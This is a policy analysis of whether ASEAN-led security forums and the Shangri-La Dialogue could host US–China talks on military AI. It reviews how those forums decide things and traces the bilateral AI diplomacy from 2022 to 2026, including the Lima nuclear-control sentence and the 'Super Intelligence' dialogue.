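# Can ASEAN-centred security forums host US–China talks on military AI?

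## The forums, who runs them, and the risks of military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence work, decision support, targeting, command or steering uncrewed systems. The term covers much more than autonomous weapons, including software that ranks targets for a human officer and programs that sort satellite images. The United States and China lead the world in military AI, and no treaty between them limits what either may do with it. Their governments have tried to discuss the subject directly, with long interruptions, and revived those talks in 2026.

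US and Chinese officials also meet every year at four Asian security gatherings: the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus), the East Asia Summit and the ASEAN Regional Forum. Both countries keep their seats at these meetings whatever the state of relations, which makes the meetings an obvious candidate to replace direct talks when those break down. It is much less clear how well they would do so, since China did not send its defence minister to either the Shangri-La Dialogue in May 2026 or the ADMM-Plus that October.

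### ASEAN and how it decides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) dates from 1967. Its members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) makes consultation and consensus the basis of ASEAN's decisions. In practice, a proposal passes unless a member government objects, even if some governments are lukewarm about it. If the members deadlock, their leaders may choose another way to decide, but this is of little use in meetings with outside powers because ASEAN leaders cannot commit the United States or China to a decision.

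The chair changes every year, in the alphabetical order of the members' English names. The Philippines holds it in 2026 and Singapore in 2027. The chair presides, consults and looks for wording that everyone can accept. But each chair has only twelve months, and a subject that matters to one may matter little to the next.

Diplomats call the bloc's claim to convene and steer the region's security meetings "ASEAN centrality". The ASEAN charter uses the phrase "primary driving force". A year before the charter, the bloc's defence ministers had said more bluntly that ASEAN was to be "in the driver's seat", in a passage that ASEAN (2021) repeats in its rules for dealing with outside powers. Larger states accept this partly for convenience. Neither the United States nor China would happily attend a regional defence meeting that the other chaired, and a group of smaller countries doesn't threaten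 either of them.

Hosting great-power diplomacy was never the main purpose of the ADMM-Plus, though. In the forum's concept paper (ASEAN, 2007), ASEAN's defence ministers wrote that they were engaging outside countries for ASEAN's benefit, to bring in expertise and resources for shared security problems. They expressed the hope that ASEAN might come to influence relations between the major powers only in the last paragraph.

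### The four forums

The ADMM-Plus is the official meeting of defence ministers from ASEAN and eight partner countries. ASEAN's own ministers first met as the ADMM in 2006. They added Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States in Hanoi in October 2010 and, according to the ministers' website, have held the larger meeting every year since 2017. ASEAN chose eight partners as a compromise, because it wanted a group small enough to be nimble but large enough to include the states that mattered.

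Under the 2021 rules, an outside power that wants to put an item on the ADMM-Plus agenda must take a proposal to its "country coordinator", the ASEAN member that manages relations with it. The coordinator passes the proposal to the chair, who puts it before a working group of defence officials. It then goes to senior officials and finally to the ASEAN ministers. ASEAN's members must also consider every new ADMM-Plus initiative before officials from all nineteen countries see it. So even a joint US–Chinese proposal on military AI would first need eleven Southeast Asian governments to let it pass, and even then the other partners could hold up any common text.

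The ministers of the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus) adopted a joint statement in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, according to Singapore's defence ministry (*ASEAN Defence Ministers’ Meeting-Plus Charts Way Forward at the 15th Anniversary*, 2025). But the founders described the ADMM-Plus as "a defence and security forum, not a military alliance", and its statements are political promises with no court or inspectorate to enforce them.

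The East Asia Summit has the same nineteen countries, but different people attend. It is a meeting of heads of state or government, chaired by the leader of that year's ASEAN chair, though countries sometimes send someone of lower rank. ASEAN's list of delegation heads shows that a national security adviser led the US delegation in 2019 and the vice-president led it in 2023. ASEAN's *EAS Participating Countries* lists a foreign ministry as the official contact for every country. Senior officials and the participants' ambassadors in Jakarta prepare the meetings, according to the Australian Mission to ASEAN's *East Asia Summit*. Energy, environment and education ministers have their own East Asia Summit meetings, but defence ministers do not.

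The leaders can issue joint statements, which Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, describes as a way to signal political will. The chair also publishes an account of the meeting, such as ASEAN's *Chairman’s Statement of the 20th East Asia Summit* from October 2025. Neither is legally binding.

The ASEAN Regional Forum has the widest membership of the ASEAN-led meetings. Philstar's *Chairman's statement of the 24th ASEAN Regional Forum* (2017) lists twenty-seven participants, including the European Union, Pakistan and North Korea, and Timor-Leste's later entry into ASEAN did not change the total. Six of the participants are nuclear-armed states. Foreign ministers attend the yearly meeting, which the host country's minister chairs, while defence officials hold a separate, lower-level dialogue. ASEAN ruled out voting in the forum's founding concept paper and promised not to move "too fast for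 those who want to go slow". In the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026), a ten-year programme dated July 2026, the ministers likewise agreed to proceed by consensus "on a voluntary basis", and amending the plan requires every participant's consent.

The Shangri-La Dialogue is not an ASEAN body, although news reports often group it with these meetings. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London-based research institute, convenes it in a Singapore hotel with the Singapore government's support. The annexes to ASEAN's charter (ASEAN, 2007) list its ministerial bodies and associated organisations. The January 2026 reprint includes the ADMM, the ASEAN Regional Forum and associated organisations such as the ASEAN Kite Council, but not the Dialogue or the IISS. According to MINDEF's *Statement on Cancellation of Shangri-La Dialogue 2021* (2021),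 the IISS decided to cancel the 2021 meeting, in close consultation with the government, after the pandemic put it in doubt.

The IISS sets the programme and invites the speakers, so no foreign ministry can veto a topic in advance. The trade-off is that the Dialogue produces no agreed text. Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, called it "a non-binding meeting" without communiqués or resolutions but thought it very effective, according to *Fresh Approaches in Tackling Emerging Security Risks*, an article in the Singapore armed forces' magazine, Pioneer.

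IISS counted 581 delegates at the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue, including 32 government ministers and 25 chiefs of defence. Attendance is optional, so China broke no obligation when its minister stayed away in May 2026. In *The Shangri-La Dialogue at 23*, Ho (2026), a China specialist at a Singapore research school, called the absence a lost opportunity for China to present its own view of regional security. The harm Ho described was to China's reputation.

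### Speeches, closed sessions, sidelines and working groups

A headline about "talks in Singapore" can refer to very different things. One is a plenary speech, in which a minister addresses a full hall and the cameras. The speech is useful for stating a position, and other governments study it closely, but the minister has to consider allies and domestic voters, and nobody in the hall has to reply.

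Singapore's defence minister hosts a closed session for ministers at the Shangri-La Dialogue each year. MINDEF's *Ministers Agree on Importance of Credible Partnerships to Secure Global Peace* puts the 2026 attendance at 31 visiting ministers and representatives. Mothership's report on the previous year's session, *Chan Chun Sing hosts ministerial roundtable over lunch at 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2025), described the Dialogue as a whole as a "safe environment" in which defence ministers could share their thoughts without being judged. Ministers may well speak more candidly in a closed session, but in-depth discussion is harder, because if the host and 31 visitors divide a two-hour lunch equally, each has less than four minutes to speak.

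Two delegations that want more time to talk can hold a sideline meeting, a private conversation outside the official programme. IISS counted hundreds of these at the 2024 Dialogue and helped to arrange just over 90, so governments evidently organise most of them themselves. Afterwards each side may publish its own summary, called a readout, and the two may not match.

ASEAN limits its ministers' informal meetings with a single partner to six a year, with no official record and no follow-on activities. These rules apply only to ASEAN's own dealings, so an American and a Chinese minister need only each other's agreement to meet. That makes the format attractive but also weak, since either minister can refuse.

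Of the four formats, only the experts' working group continues its work after the ministers' meetings end. Each ADMM-Plus group has two chairs, one from an ASEAN member and one from a partner country, and works in a three-year cycle of meetings and exercises. As of January 2026, ASEAN lists seven groups: maritime security, counter-terrorism, disaster relief, peacekeeping, military medicine, mine clearance and cyber security. None deals with AI. An AI group might do similar work to the cyber group, which has compiled a directory of contacts and a glossary of terms and run a table-top exercise. A glossary could be useful because two militaries may mean different things by "autonomous".

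### What could go wrong

Speed is the most familiar worry about military AI. If software finds a target and recommends a response in seconds, the officer in charge may not have time to question it, and political leaders may not have time to call each other. This has already happened to officers using older automated systems. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer in a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. In a crisis between the United States and China, each side would also have to assume that the other's systems were just as fast, which would give it a reason to act early.

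The risks are greater when AI is used in nuclear command. Seow (2026), in *AI’s Impact on China’s Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security*, reports on a Singapore workshop where the political scientist Stefanie Kam warned that AI could have significant implications for nuclear command, control and deterrence, and called for frameworks to prevent escalation. In a classic near miss in September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An AI system doing the same job would have no real nuclear attack to learn from. It could also mislead commanders without controlling a weapon. A rule that humans must decide whether to launch does not limit how much of their warning information comes from AI.

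Encounters between uncrewed systems, or between an uncrewed system and a crewed ship, are another risk. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew lifted a US underwater glider out of the South China Sea while its mother ship was nearby, and China returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt and there was plenty of time for diplomacy. But a commander who would never fire on a crewed vessel may feel freer to seize, ram or shoot down an uncrewed one, and the owner then has to decide whether it is worth fighting over. With more autonomy on both sides, two machines could also manoeuvre against each other in ways that neither navy had ordered. Such encounters are likely to become more common. Yang Zi, another speaker at the workshop, said that China's armed forces had trained with drone swarms and brought more drones into their joint exercises.

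An accident can also look like an attack. When a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, the Chinese pilot died, China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, and each government blamed the other's pilot. Investigators could at least try to reconstruct what the human pilots had done. If software had been flying one of the aircraft, its owner might not have known for days whether a fault, jamming or an intruder had caused the crash, and an angry rival would have been unlikely to accept that it was still checking. Ng made the general point about the South China Sea in Pioneer's *ADMM Plus Gears Up for Greater Practical Cooperation*, saying, "Once you have a mishap, your position gets entrenched".

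None of these incidents involved modern AI. They make the mechanisms plausible but don't show how often AI would trigger them. Seow also records the view that AI can strengthen armed forces without necessarily destabilising deterrence, and better sensors might have prevented the loss of the Tornado. The case for talks needs only the weaker claim that some of these accidents are likely enough, and bad enough, to justify a hotline.

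### Confidence-building measures and arms control

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. In the 1990s, the ASEAN Regional Forum made these measures the first of three planned stages, followed by preventive diplomacy and conflict resolution. Three decades later, its ministers still call confidence building their main task. The forum also keeps a directory of contacts for cyber incidents and tests the connections every year. Like most such measures, the directory is modest, inexpensive and easy to check.

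Arms control limits weapons or their use, and normally needs some way to detect violations. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and inspectors could visit bases to count them. Counting works less well for AI, because an inspector can look at a drone without learning what its software will do, and an engineer can change that software soon after the inspection.

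Pledges of human control do not fit neatly into either category. A promise that humans will make a particular decision, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, restricts conduct, but outsiders have almost no way to verify it.

At the Singapore workshop, Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute argued that Beijing prefers flexible, non-binding arrangements on AI because it fears that legal limits would hold back its military. In Zhang's account, which Seow summarises, the defence ministry is reluctant to discuss arms control for military AI at all, while the foreign ministry wants China to look like a responsible power. If that is right, a voluntary measure has a better chance than a treaty, so the forums' inability to bind their members matters less. Zhang's account also suggests a problem for the forums, because the more willing foreign ministry attends the East Asia Summit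 and the ASEAN Regional Forum, while the defence ministry, whose forces would operate the systems, attends the ADMM-Plus.

Voluntary measures are flawed because a government can stop answering the hotline when relations sour, just when the other side most needs an answer. A direct channel between Washington and Beijing has the same flaw, but it also has advantages that no forum can match. The two sides can talk in secret, take as much time as they want and proceed without anyone else's consent. A forum would therefore have to supply something that a direct channel does not.

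ASEAN-centred forums would be most valuable if they kept the United States and China in contact when relations broke down. A substantive meeting between the two countries' defence officials at a forum, held while one side had suspended the direct channel, would be evidence of this. If American and Chinese ministers have met at these forums only when they were already on speaking terms, the forums have served only as a venue. A forum might also produce a sentence on military AI that both governments accept there but had not accepted bilaterally, or set up a working group that brings officers from both militaries back to the subject the following year. It might also include the countries whose waters and airspace AI-enabled military systems will cross, which a bilateral channel excludes by design.

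## Direct US–China talks on military AI, 2022 to 2026

The case for holding US–China talks on military AI in an Asian forum assumes that the two governments cannot keep such talks going by themselves, which the record only partly supports. China cut off most regular contact between the two militaries for fifteen months in 2022 and 2023. The governments held one round of talks on AI in May 2024 and did not hold another for more than two years. But during that gap their leaders agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they discussed AI at three summits in just over six months.

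### China cancels the military talks

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, China's foreign ministry announced eight measures in retaliation, three of which cancelled military talks with the United States. The first cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the officers who would run a war in the western Pacific. The second cancelled the Defence Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of senior defence officials. The third cancelled meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, where officers from both sides review recent encounters between their ships and aircraft.

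China kept up some contact with the United States. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali that November, and their defence ministers met in Cambodia the same month, at the ADMM-Plus. The defence ministries also still had a telephone link, agreed in 2008. When a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The link was working, but Chinese officials had decided that a tense moment was a bad time to talk, whereas Americans generally think a hotline is meant for such moments.

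Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 to resume all three suspended sets of meetings. The two countries' top uniformed officers spoke by video in December. Officials held the policy talks in January 2024 and the maritime talks in April, and the theatre commanders spoke in September.

The leaders also agreed at Woodside that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI, but they assigned those talks to civilians. The restored military meetings again covered ship and aircraft encounters and each side's complaints about the other's policies. So from the start, the AI talks did not include the officers who would operate military AI.

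### One round in Geneva

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, so neither country's defence ministry led its delegation.

The delegations had different aims. According to Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, which keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The two governments' public summaries fit this account. American officials said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and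 Chinese officials said they had objected to US restrictions.

No second round followed, and neither government has explained why in any detail. The mismatch Singer describes is probably a large part of the reason. China wanted relief from chip controls, and Singer notes that Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety commitments in 2024. There was also little time left before the US election that November, and officials in Beijing may well have preferred to wait for the result.

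Taiwan was apparently not the cause this time, since China never announced that it was breaking off the AI talks. In July 2024, however, it suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which had also been held only once, in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. The Woodside agreement had therefore not ended China's practice of cancelling meetings as a form of protest.

Unofficial contact was steadier. A contributor to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, published by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that scientists and policy experts from both countries had continued to meet quietly. These "Track II" talks, in which governments do not take part, covered AI systems escaping human control, the meaning of technical terms and possible confidence-building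 measures. Experts can use such talks to test an idea before any official has to take responsibility for it, but they can't commit a navy to answering the telephone. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged the Track II work but still thought talks between the governments essential, because intense competition over AI, including its military uses, makes diplomacy more necessary.

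### The nuclear sentence of November 2024

Six months after the Geneva talks, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment. The leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that wording is too vague to hold either government to.

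According to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Xi agreed to the nuclear sentence only after a year of difficult diplomacy. The sentence covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the software that informs that decision, and it does not apply to conventional weapons. The US government had already gone further on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing such a decision as well as carrying it out. China's government also gave up little, because the Communist Party seems unlikely to want to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine.

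Still, the sentence is the clearest result of US–China diplomacy on military AI, and the two governments produced it directly, four months after China had suspended the arms-control talks and with Biden about to leave office. Lima is therefore evidence against the claim that bilateral channels can't handle the subject. The leaders may have succeeded because they asked for so little, but a nineteen-country forum would presumably have to ask for even less.

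### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in South Korea that October, but the AI talks did not resume. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two leaders agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called the summit the likely first of four meetings between them that year.

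Before the summit, CNAS wanted Trump to raise military AI, and argued that the two sides could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. Two weeks before the meeting, the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren travelled to China to argue for a different priority, the danger that people lose control of advanced AI systems, as they recount in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), high-level worry about AI had also grown in both capitals after the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, in April. This worry probably helps explain why the revived talks have mostly concerned the most powerful general-purpose models, and weapons only secondarily.

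The public record of the summit contains more about the overall relationship than about AI. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi begins by asking whether the two countries can avoid the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of rising and established powers to go to war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) refers to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". But Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the readouts and concludes that the two governments meant different things by stability. Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* adds that neither readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

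Little happened over the summer. Chow reported in July that the governments had announced few details of the dialogue, and Xiao, writing on 3 September, still gave May 2024 as the date of the last official round. Former US officials meanwhile defended talks of almost any kind. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that talks showed the United States what China was doing with AI and where it was weak. Chinese officials can read this argument too, and if each side mainly wants to learn about the other's vulnerabilities, both delegations will be careful about what they disclose.

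### New York and Washington, September 2026

Talks began on 20 September 2026 at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng were preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Bessent said the aim was to move from opacity towards transparency between the two leading AI powers. Chinese state media gave the subject much less prominence. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about economic and trade consultations and mentions AI in one sentence, with no detail beyond the fact that the teams discussed it.

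Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November 2026. They had also agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term.

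China's readout is more tentative. In Lonergan's quotation, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) attributes that offer to Xi. The Chinese passages that Lonergan sets beside the American text contain no incident channel or November date, and they use the term AI for the technology. They add the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". This wording covers all AI and specifies no decision that a person must make, so it is broader than the Lima sentence and much harder to apply.

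The two accounts may differ partly because China's readout was already public on 25 September, hours before the American fact sheet appeared. But Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's announcements either, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports. The two governments agree in their accounts that dialogue on AI should continue, but the channel, the deadline and the new name appear only in the American account.

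The channel was also undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, had proposed a similar channel within weeks of the Geneva meeting. The governments took more than two years to adopt the idea in principle, and they still had to settle the harder question of what counts as an incident.

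American officials were also divided about how far the dialogue should go. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump expressed reluctance to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These objections make it unlikely that this administration would use the dialogue to negotiate limits on what its armed forces can do, though they need not rule out a hotline.

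### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had previewed it in a speech at a dinner in New York nine days earlier. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to advance the SI Dialogue and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he said they had agreed to set up the alert channel. A Chinese-language account of the dinner on Phoenix's news site 凤凰网 (2026) described this only as a hope to build such a channel with China. In that account, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who also spoke, called for cooperation on trade, technology and cultural exchange and did not mention the channel.

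On 20 November, back from Shenzhen, Bessent announced something that sounds much larger. The interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries from Reuters, contains the pledge in three versions:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
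- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Each version would bind the two armed forces differently. The first might require human involvement when a drone picks its own route around an air-defence battery, since choosing a route under fire is arguably a military decision. The third would not cover that drone, and perhaps not the software that chooses targets either, once a person had ordered the operation to begin. Nobody has published a definition of "major". The wording also differs from Lima, where the leaders affirmed human *control* over one decision. An officer who approves a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour is certainly *involved* in choosing them, but may not control the choice.

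There is no sign of a written text of the pledge. AsiaOne's report cites no document and includes no Chinese comment, and as of early December the Chinese government does not appear to have published a statement confirming the pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent probably didn't invent the exchange, since Xi had been publicly calling for human control of AI since September and would have had no reason to object to a general statement of it. But the claim that China has accepted a rule about conventional military operations currently depends on one American official's televised remarks. The evidence for the Lima sentence is much stronger because each government published it separately.

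There is also little public evidence of the exchange due by November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the SI Dialogue by the end of the month. They may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, or officials may have met privately. If neither is true, the dialogue missed its first deadline. The next obvious occasion is the fourth Trump–Xi meeting, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

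Encouragingly, the talks continued despite a dispute over chips. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Export controls had contributed to the failure of the Geneva talks, but this time Xi still met Trump, and Bessent maintained that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use.

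### Finance officials at the table

China Daily names three people at the New York consultations, all economic officials: He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The choice makes some sense, because Bessent and He already had a working channel in their regular meetings on tariffs. Treasury officials also understand what a cyberattack on the banks would do.

Bessent, however, has no authority over the Pentagon, and He Lifeng has none over the Chinese armed forces. He Lifeng sits in the State Council, China's civilian cabinet, while the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs. The economic and military chains of command meet only at Xi. Trump and Xi can agree on a principle for their armed forces, but the officials who follow it up therefore can't turn it into instructions for a ship's captain, and they may not know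 which questions the captain would ask.

Bessent has described the incident channel as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, according to EconoTimes. A Chinese company's model breaking into hospital networks would clearly qualify. It is unclear whether the SI channel would also cover a group of Chinese naval drones that lost contact with their operators near Taiwan and kept moving towards a US destroyer. China would have minutes to explain the malfunction, and the person who knew about it would be a naval officer. The officer's superiors could try the older military lines, but nothing in those arrangements obliges either side to disclose that software was in control.

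The civilian talks have no regular place for other questions, including the use of AI to interpret nuclear warning data, the testing that targeting software should pass before officers rely on it, and the meaning of a "major" operation. Defence officials from both countries could discuss these in the Defence Policy Coordination Talks, which exist for such policy questions. No public announcement suggests that the leaders have told them to do so.

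Leaving the subject to trade negotiators carries a further risk, because officials who bargain over tariffs and AI in the same week will notice that they can exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other. A hotline is most useful when neither side treats it as a favour. Singer warned in May against any deal in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

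### Two cases for modest talks

Lonergan argues that it is more useful to assess the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental escalation less likely, and that arms control is the wrong standard. They fail as arms control, as Lonergan acknowledges, because they limit no weapon, leave the balance of AI power unchanged, and include no means of verification or enforcement.

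The argument depends on both governments fearing something besides losing the race, and Lonergan offers evidence that they do. AI could improve each military's intelligence, targeting and command, so neither will give it up. But both also worry about its role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in a 2021 position paper Chinese officials acknowledged that military AI could deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that Beijing, unlike Washington, also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. Even with partly different fears, the two governments can want the same hotline, but they may disagree about when it should be used.

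Lonergan draws on the Cold War for guidance, and one agreement from that period is a fair test for the SI channel. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could risk war, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The agreement had no inspectors and limited no weapons, but a duty officer could tell from the text when to call. By that standard, the SI channel is still only an intention.

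Even some people who are deeply suspicious of agreements with China accept modest talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by R Street, a free-market institute in Washington, supports crisis channels and even efforts to build consensus on AI-enabled military systems, because neither would constrain American AI development. It objects to enforceable limits, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example of what mere talks can lead to. Talks therefore have fairly broad support in Washington if they stay modest.

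In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. They describe the September summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. They last revised the piece hours before the White House released its fact sheet, but their description still seems about right, because the fact sheet is one government's summary rather than an agreement that both have signed.

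Godek and Elmgren make a similar case in more detail in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose a standing dialogue on AI incidents and examine what has kept other US–China talks going. They conclude that the meetings should be regular, the subject narrow, and the benefits clear to both sides. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement.

These meetings are an awkward model because China cancelled them in August 2022, even though they were regular and narrow in scope. The routine seems to have helped afterwards, though. Within five months of Xi agreeing to resume them, officers were meeting again under the same agreement, with largely the same agenda. The AI talks had no such routine, and after the Geneva round lapsed, it took another summit to restart them. The evidence supports regular meetings as a way to recover from a rupture, but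 gives much less reason to expect them to prevent one.

### Why the talks stopped

Political will explains the 2022 break. The channels worked, but Beijing closed them to punish Washington over Taiwan, and it could close the SI channel for the same reason. Holding the meeting in Singapore or Manila would not obviously change this, since a minister who wants to protest can stay at home, as China's did twice in 2026.

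The Geneva talks failed first because one delegation came to discuss extreme risks and the other came to discuss chips. The same mismatch could just as easily have occurred in Kuala Lumpur. Political will was also lacking afterwards, at least in Washington, where the new administration took almost sixteen months to agree to restart talks. By contrast, the two governments agreed on the sentence about nuclear weapons because the subject was narrow and both persisted for a year.

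In 2026 the leaders are willing to talk and their economic officials meet often, but their military talks were not designed to cover AI, and defence officials have no evident role in the AI talks. This problem differs from the earlier ones and is the most relevant to the Asian forums. The simplest solution would be for Trump and Xi to add defence officials to the SI Dialogue or put AI on the agenda of the Defence Policy Coordination Talks. They could do either without asking the other seventeen ADMM-Plus governments. If they do neither, the ADMM-Plus has the advantage that both countries' defence ministries already belong to it.

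Multilateral meetings have helped these talks, though none of them was ASEAN-led. Biden and Xi met at Woodside and Lima, and Trump and Xi in South Korea and Shenzhen, when both leaders were travelling to that year's APEC summit. APEC deals with economics, has no meeting of defence ministers and did not draft the commitments on military AI. Its summits helped by giving the leaders a scheduled occasion to meet, so neither had to ask the other for a meeting. The Shangri-La Dialogue gives defence ministers a similar occasion every year.

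## The Shangri-La Dialogue, 2022 to 2026

The US defence secretary attended all five Shangri-La Dialogues from 2022 to 2026 and China's defence minister attended the first three, but they held talks only in 2022 and 2024. Neither government mentioned AI in its account of either meeting. AI came up repeatedly at the 2026 Dialogue, where a Chinese general called for rules on its military use. But the general was a professor leading a delegation of scholars and had no authority to negotiate.

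| Year | Head of the Chinese delegation | Contact with the US defence secretary | AI in the public accounts of that contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | General Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Sideline meeting of almost an hour | None |
| 2023 | General Li Shangfu, defence minister | Handshake at dinner, after China declined a meeting | None |
| 2024 | Admiral Dong Jun, defence minister | Sideline meeting of 75 minutes | None |
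| 2025 | Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, vice-president of the National Defense University | No ministerial meeting | None |
| 2026 | Major General Meng Xiangqing, professor at the same university | One delegate's question after the US speech | None |

### Two meetings and a handshake

Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe met on 10 June 2022 at Wei's request. According to Radio Free Asia's *U.S.-China defense chiefs meet at Asia security summit* (2022), these were the first face-to-face talks between the two countries' defence chiefs since Joe Biden became president seventeen months earlier. Garamone's *Austin Meets With Chinese Counterpart in Singapore*, a Pentagon news article, reports that officials set aside thirty minutes, but the ministers talked for nearly twice as long, mostly about Taiwan. Austin urged the Chinese armed forces to take a more active part in crisis communication, and an American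 official described Wei as "responsive to that". According to the readout from China's State Council, the two ministers agreed to maintain high-level communication and keep their differences from turning into conflict.

Eight weeks later, China cancelled three sets of military talks in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Wei may have meant what he told Austin in Singapore, but a minister's encouraging answer did not prevent the cancellations.

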